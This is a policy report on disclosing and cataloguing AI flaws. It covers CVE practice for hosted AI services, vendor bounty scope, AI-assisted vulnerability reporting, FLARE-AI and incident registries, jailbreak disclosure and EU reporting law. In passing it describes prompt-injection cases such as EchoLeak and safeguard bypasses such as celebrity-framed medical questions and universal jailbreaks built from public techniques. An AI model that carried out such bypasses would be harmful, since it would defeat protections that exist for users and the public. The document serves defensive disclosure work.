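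In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme and told finders to use its bug bounty or a direct submission form. If restrictive bounty terms also applied to the form, Anthropic would lose its right to decide first whether to assign a CVE ID.

Microsoft and Google have gone further than OpenAI on hosted services. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would assign CVE IDs to critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. Google made a similar commitment for Google Cloud that November. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got its ID under Microsoft's new policy. Each company rates its own flaws, so it has a good deal of discretion over which ones count as critical. Critical starts at 9.0 on the CVSS scale, so the Kiro Web flaw, at 8.8, would have fallen just below the threshold.

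Amazon published that record anyway, which is the best available evidence of its practice. But one record does not establish a general rule, and outsiders cannot know how many other flaws in its hosted services Amazon has fixed without assigning them CVE identifiers.

### Flaws that customers cannot repair

The best reason to assign CVE identifiers to flaws in hosted services is that fixing a flaw does not undo any damage it has already caused. For example, a hospital whose assistant was open to an EchoLeak-style attack may need to find out whether patient letters left its systems. CVE's rules allow for this by recommending disclosure when others need to make a "risk assessment", even if those others have nothing to install.

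A CVE identifier also makes it easier to track a provider's security history. If a hosted assistant leaks data through image links in March and again in October, two CVE Records would let a buyer see that the problem recurred and ask whether the first repair worked. Without those records, the buyer has to rely on blog posts by researchers, who may use different names for the same flaw.

Opponents of numbering flaws in hosted services can point to the burden. A large provider may repair dozens of flaws a week, many of them before anyone outside could have exploited them. Each record would take staff time, add to a list that already grows by about 100,000 a year, and give administrators nothing to patch. Voluntary publication can also penalise honest providers, because one that numbers twenty flaws looks less secure than a competitor that repairs forty and publishes none.

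Patching tools could fairly easily filter out CVE records that need no action from users by skipping every record with the hosted-service tag, provided that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) remember to apply it. It is harder to keep companies that disclose more vulnerabilities from looking less secure while each company chooses its own threshold for assigning an identifier.

A reasonable threshold would be whether an attacker could have reached customers' data or acted in their accounts before the repair. That would cover Kiro Web and EchoLeak but exclude a flaw that an engineer fixed before release. For customers to judge whether a flaw affected them, the record would also need to give the dates of exposure, the kinds of data at risk and whether the provider had checked its logs.

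### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists that Gartner, a market research company, published for nine AI categories. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and standard security contact files for a way to report flaws, and found none for 96 vendors, or 36 percent. Another 40 percent paid for reports through a bug bounty, and 16 percent had a formal disclosure programme without rewards. Most of the rest offered only a contact address.

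Only 48 vendors, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows how often policies placed some types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
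|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation failure | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial example | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71 percent for prompt injection represents ten of fourteen mentions, in a sample of 264 vendors, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures. Vendors readily accept flaws defined by a familiar security failure but mostly reject those defined by what a model wrote.

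Their reasons for rejecting reports resemble the arguments about CVE. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that reports could not be reproduced. Google declines jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent entirely. OpenAI argues that problems with model behaviour are not separate flaws it can fix directly. These are reasonable grounds for refusing to pay a bounty, but being hard to fix is a poor reason to refuse a flaw a CVE ID.

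Piao and colleagues studied which reports vendors accept, not which flaws they assign IDs to. A vendor may pay for a report and fix the flaw without ever publishing an ID. Conversely, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a policy that did not mention AI flaws, yet it patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code and published an advisory. The 115 vendors that the researchers class as "silent" on AI may therefore be more open than their policies suggest.

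A product that relies on someone else's model may not reveal whose model it is, so a finder may report a flaw to a company that can't fix it, or not know which company to ask for a CVE ID. Many vendors also don't address AI flaws in their policies; about half of model providers do, compared with 17 percent of other AI vendors.

### When a company numbers its own flaws

A supplier has an interest in publishing few CVE IDs, because customers ask about them and journalists count them. As a CNA, the supplier usually writes the first public description of a flaw, chooses the weakness type and often supplies the only severity score. It can therefore make a flaw look minor even when it publishes a record.

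Letting suppliers decide first still makes sense, because they know their own code and outsiders often get things wrong. In *Becoming a CVE Naming Authority for your project*, Freire (2025), who works at the software company Red Hat, urged open-source maintainers to become CNAs so that they could stop dubious AI-assisted reports from becoming CVE Records. Freire mentioned the questionable CVEs reported against curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A later case supports the concern. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the curl project decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free tool that checks open-source code, did not describe vulnerabilities.

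The control over ID assignment that lets curl reject bad reports would also let a less scrupulous supplier reject valid ones. Letting finders decide would replace this conflict of interest with another, because researchers and security companies gain reputation from the IDs they collect.

The CVE Program has several checks on suppliers. A finder can dispute a refusal to assign an identifier, but in the anonymised case from the program's January 2026 minutes, the researcher had help from a second CNA. A finder without that help might well have given up.

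Security companies that are CNAs are a weaker check than they appear, because their scopes usually exclude products that another CNA covers. The cloud security company Wiz can assign IDs to flaws it discovers only if they are "not in another CNA's scope", according to the CVE Program's *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024). If Wiz found a flaw in ChatGPT, it would have to ask OpenAI for an ID first. If OpenAI agreed that the flaw was a vulnerability but declined to assign an ID, Wiz would probably still need a CNA of last resort to assign one.

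CNAs of last resort can act without the supplier's agreement, but they depend on the evidence they receive. They can ask a finder to demonstrate a flaw in downloadable software on an old copy. The old version of a hosted model may be gone by the time they look, and only the provider has the logs. This check is therefore weakest for hosted services, for which OpenAI also commits to the least in its policy.

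The Board can remove a CNA for serious or repeated breaches of the rules, but this threat has little effect when most of the relevant rules are recommendations. None of these checks can work when a provider's own staff find and fix a flaw on its servers, because nobody outside the company knows about the flaw.

### More reports than people can check

By August 2026, GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE IDs that year, which one of its managers believed was an annual record for any CNA. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's vulnerability team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. In the first four months of the year, many AI-generated reports were plainly wrong. Most later ones were valid, but the errors became harder to spot, and some maintainers found it quicker to change the code than to work out whether a report was right.

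On 30 July, the CVE Program held an online forum on AI-enabled discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The CVE Program (2026) reports strong agreement among those surveyed that AI had increased their workload. Some described receiving ten times as many reports as before. Researchers were generally positive about automation, while open-source maintainers tended to see little reduction in manual work. The organisers treated the survey as a trial, and people under strain were probably more likely to attend, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of problems than of their extent.

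Speakers disagreed about how serious the growth is. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming system, and that a longer list of names does not mean the world is less safe. This is a fair point about risk, but someone still has to check that each name refers to a real flaw that no other name covers. At a conference the following week, Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who works at Intel, doubted that the programme could keep up. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA was confident that it would "find a way to scale".

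The staff shortage also affects which flaws get their own IDs. According to the CVE Program's August minutes, one CNA cited rising volumes as a reason for grouping several vulnerabilities in one record. CNAs of last resort increasingly receive reports about abandoned projects or products whose suppliers are too busy to confirm the flaws. Disputed flaws in models join the same queue, and they take longer to assess than ordinary memory errors because someone has to repeat the attack many times.

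CISA wants better CVE records as well as faster ones, and its 2025 roadmap, *CVE Quality for a Cyber Secure Future*, promised new minimum standards for them. For AI products, a useful standard would require CNAs to state where an attacker's text enters the system and which models they tested. The one-sentence description of EchoLeak would not meet that standard.

Meanwhile, governments are encouraging efforts to find more vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle is a US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds, and California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in August. In *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the law firm Wiley expects state initiatives like California's to lead people to find more vulnerabilities and find them faster.

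### Letting AI companies number other people's flaws

A CVE Program trial lets leading AI developers assign IDs to flaws their models find in other people's software. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and a human check of each finding. Participants must also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer doesn't want one. They should not assign an ID if the attack works only in an unsupported set-up or has no real practical importance.

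Suppose Claude finds a flaw in an image library that two volunteers maintain. Anthropic first checks whether the library's supplier is a CNA. If it is, Anthropic may not assign the ID. If the library's security policy names another CNA, Anthropic has to work with that one unless its terms make this impossible. Otherwise, Anthropic writes to tell the volunteers that they can choose any CNA. If no other CNA has assigned an ID and published a record after 72 hours, Anthropic may do both.

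Volunteers who are sent a message on a Friday evening could therefore lose their choice by Monday evening. Publishing a record that soon would also alert attackers before a fix exists. To prevent this, the pilot requires participants to notify maintainers before disclosure and avoid unnecessary exposure, so the 72 hours should be a minimum wait rather than a target.

Anthropic's own deadlines are much longer, though it is shortening them. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will normally wait 30 days before disclosing those of high or critical severity and 45 days before disclosing others, down from 90 days for both. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. This makes secrecy less useful, but it does not give volunteers more time.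 Anthropic offers to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them a large batch of reports.

Human checking limits how many of these findings become CVE Records. By November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent of those. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false. VulnCheck counted 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Readers can later use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic has not altered the details, but it cannot replace a CVE ID because nobody else can tell from it which flaw it refers to.

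Under the pilot, any vulnerability that a participating AI company discloses in someone else's product should get a CVE ID if it meets CVE's criteria, whatever its severity. OpenAI's policy for its own products is less strict. OpenAI would therefore assign an ID to a minor flaw in a volunteer's library but could leave an equally minor flaw in Codex without one. The CVE Program could reasonably ask participants to apply the same standard to their own products as to other people's.

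The pilot runs for six months. If it began when the two companies got their temporary status, its formal review will probably fall in early 2027. The programme may then extend, expand, change or end it. In August, the Board asked a small group to examine scope, duplicate findings and credit, according to the CVE Program minutes. Duplicates may be the most urgent of these, because two companies' models can find the same flaw in the same week, and each company could start its own 72-hour wait.

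### Funding and the European alternatives

All of these arrangements depend on a programme that nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when CISA extended its contract with MITRE just before it ran out. Cerkovnik now describes the finances as sound, but the scare led some CNAs to look for support elsewhere. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation, moved from MITRE's supervision to that of the EU agency ENISA. DIVD argues in *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* that disclosure is too important to depend on one organisation in one country.

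ENISA became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in 2025, and has since sought to become a Top-Level Root, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*. That status would let it manage the whole programme alongside CISA and MITRE. ENISA supervises 20 CNAs, eight of which came from MITRE. They include AISLE, a company that uses AI for security work.

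A Root can add rules for its own CNAs if its Top-Level Root approves and the rules don't conflict with the general ones. ENISA could, for example, require its CNAs to assign CVE identifiers to serious flaws in hosted AI services. The effect would be limited because existing CNAs choose whether to move to ENISA, so a company that disliked the requirement could stay under MITRE. Moving to ENISA also doesn't protect a CNA from another US funding failure, since its records still go onto the same CVE List.

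The European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which ENISA runs under EU law, holds a European copy of much of the data. Its entries have EUVD numbers, but the database is built around CVE IDs, though ENISA does not regard it as a duplicate. The EUVD would be useful if the American systems went offline, but less so for a flaw in a hosted model that no CNA had agreed to number.

GCVE, which CIRCL in Luxembourg launched in April 2025, is a more independent alternative to CVE, with no central body that hands out numbers. Each participating authority sets its own rules for what to number and includes its own code in every identifier it issues. Existing CVE IDs use the code 0, so CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) can also appear as GCVE-0-2025-32711.

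An authority in GCVE could assign an identifier to a server-side flaw that OpenAI had declined to number, or even to a jailbreak, without asking a Root. Users would then have to decide which authorities to trust. The naming problem that led to CVE in 1999 could also return, since two authorities could give the same ChatGPT flaw different identifiers.

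## Reporting schemes for flaws that CVE leaves out

A hiring model that marks down older applicants, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and a jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions usually get no CVE ID, because no attacker gains access to data or systems. People who find such flaws still need somewhere to report them, and makers of similar models may need to hear about them too. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to report such flaws and share them with other makers, and a few public databases already record some of them.

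### Judging a model by its own description

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a counterpart to CVE called Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE). CVE applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, whereas the definition of a flaw under CFE would depend on the model card, a document in which a developer describes its model. The developer would have to state the model's intent, such as producing images free of demographic bias, and its scope, which excludes known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. For example, hate speech would be a flaw in a chatbot whose developer promises in the card to block it, but not in a model whose developer warns there that it has no safeguards.

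Under this scheme, a finder sends the developer a set of inputs and outputs and explains how they violate the card. The developer checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether they violate the card. If it rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data. Software would also rerun the samples on later versions of the model, since retraining can bring a flaw back.

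The panel is needed mainly because models are expected to make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a card states that a malware detector misses 10 percent of malicious files, so one missed file does not prove the card wrong. Suppose a finder tests 100 malicious files and the detector misses 18. A detector with a true miss rate of 10 percent would miss at least that many only about 1 percent of the time, so the report looks sound. But this calculation assumes a fair sample. A finder who tried 5,000 files and submitted the worst 100 could make a detector that performs as stated look broken, and the developer may be the only one with enough data to show that the sample was unfair.

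The scheme's main weakness is that developers write the cards. One of the paper's examples of a scope statement is "Prompt injections are out of scope", and a developer could exclude most of its embarrassing flaws the same way. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. If enough people use a general chatbot for medical questions, for example, that use would come into scope even if the card doesn't mention it. They don't specify how many people are enough.

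Participants at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference tried out the process, using model cards, statistical reports and a panel to settle disputes. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider this proof that the process is feasible. The trial is weaker evidence that it would work under ordinary conditions, in which a developer has not agreed in advance to take part.

### A standard report and a centre to receive it

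The next proposal, from 34 authors in March 2025, dealt more with logistics. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes its three main parts. One is a standard report in which finders would record the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, the report should also include how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

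Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept safety flaws as well as security ones. Longpre and Appel say an email address is not enough, because finders should be able to stay anonymous and still answer questions while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw.

The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including other developers, sites that host models and companies that build products on them. It would publish the flaw after a delay and decide on requests to extend it. This part is the most ambitious because the centre would need to know whose model each product uses.

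### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, an open-source website released on 1 July 2026, puts part of this proposal into practice. A user fills in one form, and the site turns the answers into a standard report for several organisations.

Its developers began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI companies, security bodies and public databases. Their reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. Only two asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

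Between June and August 2025, the team showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted details, so the team compromised by showing users only the questions that apply to their case.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process, and the site directs the user to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the user files a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. "Vulnerability" has a broader meaning here than in CVE, so a user could file a jailbreak as one even though it would get no CVE ID.

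Six fields are compulsory:

- an identifier for the reporter, who can stay anonymous
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

The long version has up to 30 fields. Users can add steps to reproduce the flaw, success rates, evidence files, their country, plans for publication and a session identifier that helps the developer find the session in its logs. Developers asked for more detail about the system than most forms collect. For Claude, they need to know the model version, the mode, and whether the user reached it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product.

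The paper's sample report shows that these fields can mislead. It describes an attack that combined two features of OpenAI's API to recover the final layer of weights from two of the company's models, ada and babbage. But the report lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, and the question about real-world harm is marked yes, although the attack was a researcher's test. Anyone who sorted reports by these fields would not connect this one with ada or babbage, and would count a test as an incident.

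When the form is complete, the site suggests recipients based on the answers, such as the developer of the named model, CERT/CC for a security flaw, or an incident database for harm that has already occurred. The user chooses among them, or downloads the report as a machine-readable file and sends it privately. The team has designed conversions from this file to the formats that CERT/CC and other recipients use.

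### What FLARE-AI has shown so far

The tests of FLARE-AI were small. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found before, and told the team about ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and having no place to explain an uploaded file. The team fixed these problems. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the site leads to more reports, faster sorting or better coordination. The tests therefore support the design of the form, but do not show that it gets more flaws fixed.

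According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the site was still a demonstration at its release and delivered reports to only a few organisations. For other recipients, it produced a list of addressees and a file to download. This saves some work, because a finder who wants to tell a dozen organisations about one flaw might otherwise spend a day or more on forms.

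The most useful connection is to CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff and a specialist AI response team will review the reports, contact affected companies and, where appropriate, issue CVE IDs and public notes, according to *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A finder therefore does not need to know in advance whether a flaw qualifies for CVE. In 2019, the company Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. The flaw never got a CVE ID, but CERT/CC published a note on it that people could cite.

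FLARE-AI is not a registry and does not store reports centrally. Each report has its own long random code, so two people who report the same jailbreak create two codes, which the site does not link. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports could flood recipients, and suggested software that detects similar ones. The team does not list this feature among its major changes.

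### What the registries count

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to a CVE list for AI flaws. Contributors submit entries on security, ethics and performance, so both bias and data leaks can qualify. AVID separates vulnerabilities from reports, which are concrete cases, and one vulnerability can have several reports. AVID has grown slowly. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found 40 vulnerabilities on its website, none newer than 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025.

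One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that rates whether a text is positive or negative. The model gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by a country's name. A Twitter user had pointed this out in March 2022, and the developer's model card now lists it as a known bias. Under the 2024 proposal, this bias might not qualify for a CFE, because a developer can put known problems out of scope. AVID records it anyway, which is more useful to companies that haven't read the model card.

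The AI Incident Database (AIID) is much larger. It records events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, drawing mostly on news stories. In March 2026 it had 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports. It also accepts "issues", meaning harms that have not happened yet. Editors can label an incident by type of harm or technical cause, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries lack these labels. A developer could therefore learn from AIID that a chatbot harmed someone, but often could not tell what to repair.

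AIID probably leads AVID because events are easier to catalogue than flaws. An event has a date, a place and a victim, so an editor can tell when four newspapers are covering the same one. Journalists have also already done much of the research. Flaws are harder to tell apart, and someone has to test a model to confirm them.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques that attackers use against AI, such as poisoning training data. An ATLAS technique therefore resembles a CWE weakness more than a CVE ID. MITRE also runs a form for sharing AI incidents, with 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. The form offers no way to publish submissions, so outsiders cannot tell how many organisations use it.

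Cattell and colleagues observed in 2024 that AVID, AIID and ATLAS had no process for coordinated disclosure and no way for developers to contest an entry. These gaps matter more for a registry of flaws than for a news archive, because a flaw report based on one biased sample could damage a sound product's reputation.

### Numbers for safety hazards

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025, all Red Hat staff) proposes an identifier for safety flaws, the AI Safety Hazard (ASH) ID. The ID would appear alongside any CVE IDs in a machine-readable "system card" that lists the flaws fixed in each version of an AI product.

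In their example, users of a health chatbot discover they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The maker's safety team gives the flaw the ID ASH-2025-0142, adjusts a filter, adds an instruction to the system prompt, and publishes version 1.3 of the card with the ID and a summary of the fix. A clinic that uses the chatbot could then see that it needs version 1.3, which it could not have learned from a CVE search.

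Sidhpurwala and colleagues had earlier suggested a committee to manage such numbers. Without one, they would let each maker assign its own, which they admit could cause confusion and overlapping IDs. Overlap would be almost certain because the format contains only a year and a running number, so two companies could each issue an ASH-2025-0142 for unrelated flaws. ASH IDs could avoid this by including the issuer's code, as GCVE IDs do.

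A harder problem is that the proposal gives the finder no role. It lacks even the weak checks that CVE places on suppliers, so a company that assigns its own hazard numbers can decide that a reported jailbreak is not a hazard, and the finder cannot appeal.

| Scheme | What one entry records | How it gets in | Identifier | Size and activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | A vulnerability, or a concrete case of one | A contributor submits it | AVID number | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports; little recent activity |
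| AIID | An event with alleged harm or near-harm | Mostly through news reports | Incident number | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 |
| ATLAS | An attack technique | MITRE adds it | Technique number | Number of privately shared incidents unknown |
| ASH | A safety hazard in one system | The system's maker assigns it | ASH-year-number | Proposal |
| FLARE-AI | One person's report | Anyone completes the form | Random code | Demonstration since July 2026 |

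### Telling several developers at once

Jailbreaks and other flaws in one company's model often affect other companies' models, so someone who reports a flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed. That company may also reveal the method when it announces its fix, before the others have started on theirs.

Coordinated disclosure to many companies is meant to prevent this. The finder or a coordinator first tests which models are affected, then tells all of the developers on the same day and sets one date for publication. CERT/CC has done this for conventional software since 1988. The date has to suit developers who repair at different speeds, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2 percent chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak among twelve recipients would be 22 percent. A coordinator might therefore send the full prompt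 only to developers whose models fail the test, and a general warning to everyone else.

Bounty contracts can prevent this kind of disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but finders must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether a finder who has signed may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish once the timing is agreed and report the same jailbreak to other companies.

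Elsewhere, a finder may get no substantive answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it later. They don't have direct evidence that this was xAI's reason.

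They propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited period, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty funded by AI companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies, so the pair know the problem first-hand but also work in a field that would benefit. The funding is a weak point because the companies would be paying the organisation that grades them.

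The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can share information about such flaws, but outsiders don't know how much they use it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which operators of critical infrastructure would exchange warnings about AI threats. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks still described the centre as something to be established. The centre's proposed members are mainly organisations that use AI, so it would not necessarily give an independent finder a way to reach the developers of several models.

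*From Bugs to Bypasses*, a 2025 blog post by Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre, discusses how developers could adapt software disclosure programmes to cover bypasses of AI safeguards. It offers advice to developers and does not set up a reporting service.

### Legal risks for finders

Testing a model for harmful output often breaks its terms of use. Some terms forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a company could apply either ban to a researcher who sends 10,000 prompts to measure how often an attack works. A good flaw report needs that measurement. Many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so a company's promise not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

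A safe harbour is a commitment not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith. In the version that Longpre and Appel favour, a company publishes rules for testers and promises not to take legal action against them unless it has evidence that they broke the rules. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which matters to a student who cannot afford a lawyer.

Well-written rules would make it hard for a criminal who gets caught to pass as a researcher. They could require testers to report a working jailbreak promptly, keep the output private and stay out of other people's accounts. Someone who had used a jailbreak for months without telling anyone would not qualify.

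However, a company's promise of protection does not bind prosecutors or other people whose data a test exposed, and it cannot make illegal images legal to possess. Child safety groups therefore advised the FLARE-AI team to send such evidence only to the proper authorities, and to let finders file a separate report that names the model but leaves out the material. The company also writes its own rules, so it can promise protection for ordinary hacking but not for jailbreaks.

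Legislation could close some of these gaps, but recent American bills do not. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four of the bills have become law. None of the ten creates a new offence for researchers or contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model. The review covers people who use AI to test other systems, not those who test the AI itself. It raises the concern that developers with a legal duty to plan for cyberattacks will refuse more requests that merely look suspicious.

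Connecticut's law goes furthest, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, so an authorised test does not count as one. This would not help somebody who jailbreaks a chatbot without permission, and most independent finders lack permission.

### Widening CVE or building a second system

The best argument for adding these flaws to CVE is that the old naming problem could otherwise return, and the same jailbreak could have one number at its developer, another in AVID and a third at CERT/CC. Whether a flaw qualifies for a CVE ID can also change. A jailbreak that produces only text today could qualify next month if the developer lets the same model run commands, and with separate systems the same attack could then have two numbers.

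A separate list of AI flaws could supply shared numbers to link the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI comparison, much as CVE links vulnerability databases. Entries could cite a CVE ID wherever one exists, which would also cover jailbreaks that later become vulnerabilities.

Widening CVE would also create work for the people who use it now. Many companies have software that prompts a product check for each CVE ID, and some have deadlines for repairs. A record for a biased hiring model would start the same process, even though it would have a CVSS score of zero and there would be no patch to install. Administrators would probably filter such records out, leaving the flaws no more visible than before.

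Both options assume that people can count safety flaws, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. In research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave, combining simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, or 165 combinations. If a developer can block most of these with one new filter, giving each combination its own number would greatly exaggerate the problem. A single number for all of them would be equally unhelpful if the filter stopped only half.

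Bias is also difficult to register, because it exists only as a difference between rates, and people disagree about how large a difference is acceptable. A register could still assign an identifier to a testable claim, such as "version 3 rejects applicants over 50 twice as often as equally qualified younger ones". Each entry would have to include the sample and the method. The register would be closer to a catalogue of test results than to a list of bugs, and nobody should use the number of entries to compare developers.

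The case for publication also depends on what readers can do with the information. Publishing a software vulnerability can help attackers, but it also prompts thousands of administrators to install a patch. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point to the history of open-source software, where they argue that openness led people to find more flaws and fix them faster. That history is less relevant to a hosted chatbot, which only its provider can fix. Publishing a prompt that gets the chatbot to give weapons advice would help attackers immediately, while most users could do nothing with it.

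Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026, reflects this difference. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four judgements: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the top score for ease of obtaining, so publication can make a flaw more severe. Severity can also fall as other tools catch up. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a widely used Java logging library. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A register of jailbreaks would therefore need dated scores and somebody to revise them.

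Keeping every flaw secret also has drawbacks, because a buyer cannot tell a developer that repairs jailbreaks in two days from one that ignores them, and the makers of similar models don't know what to test. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish a general description and withhold the details that make an attack work, as would Barton-Cooper and Gleave. This is a sensible compromise, though it makes duplicates harder to spot. Two entries that read "role-play bypasses weapons filter" might describe the same jailbreak or different ones, and only people who could see the prompts would know.

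A second system linked to CVE seems better than a wider CVE. Unlike CVE, it could require a success rate and a model version, and it could keep the prompts confidential while publishing the developer's name, the dates and the status of the repair. It should leave events to AIID, which already handles them well. CERT/CC is the most plausible operator because it can see the confidential reports, has a working link to FLARE-AI and can assign a CVE ID when a flaw turns out to qualify. CERT/CC would need staff who can repeat an attack hundreds of times on several companies' models, and permission from those companies to do so.

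## Reporting duties in the European Union

Reporting to CERT/CC, FLARE-AI and the incident databases is voluntary, but the European Union has made some reports compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) has required makers of software and hardware to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. The AI Act (2024) requires reports of serious incidents, but so far only from developers of the most capable models. The NIS2 Directive (2022) covers organisations such as hospitals and cloud providers, and is the legal basis of ENISA's vulnerability database, the EUVD. None of the three laws requires a CVE ID or an EUVD number.

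### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", which are software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. It has no separate category for AI, and coverage depends on whether customers run the product themselves. In July 2026 the European Commission published non-binding guidance on this and other questions. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application that people reach only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product.

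Most AI apps do little of their work on the phone, so how the CRA treats servers matters more. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security company SCHUTZWERK, explains that the CRA counts "remote data processing" as part of a product if the processing happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or took responsibility for its development. It doesn't matter who owns the servers. A chatbot app that sends every question to its developer's servers meets all three conditions, so a flaw on those servers counts as a flaw in the product.

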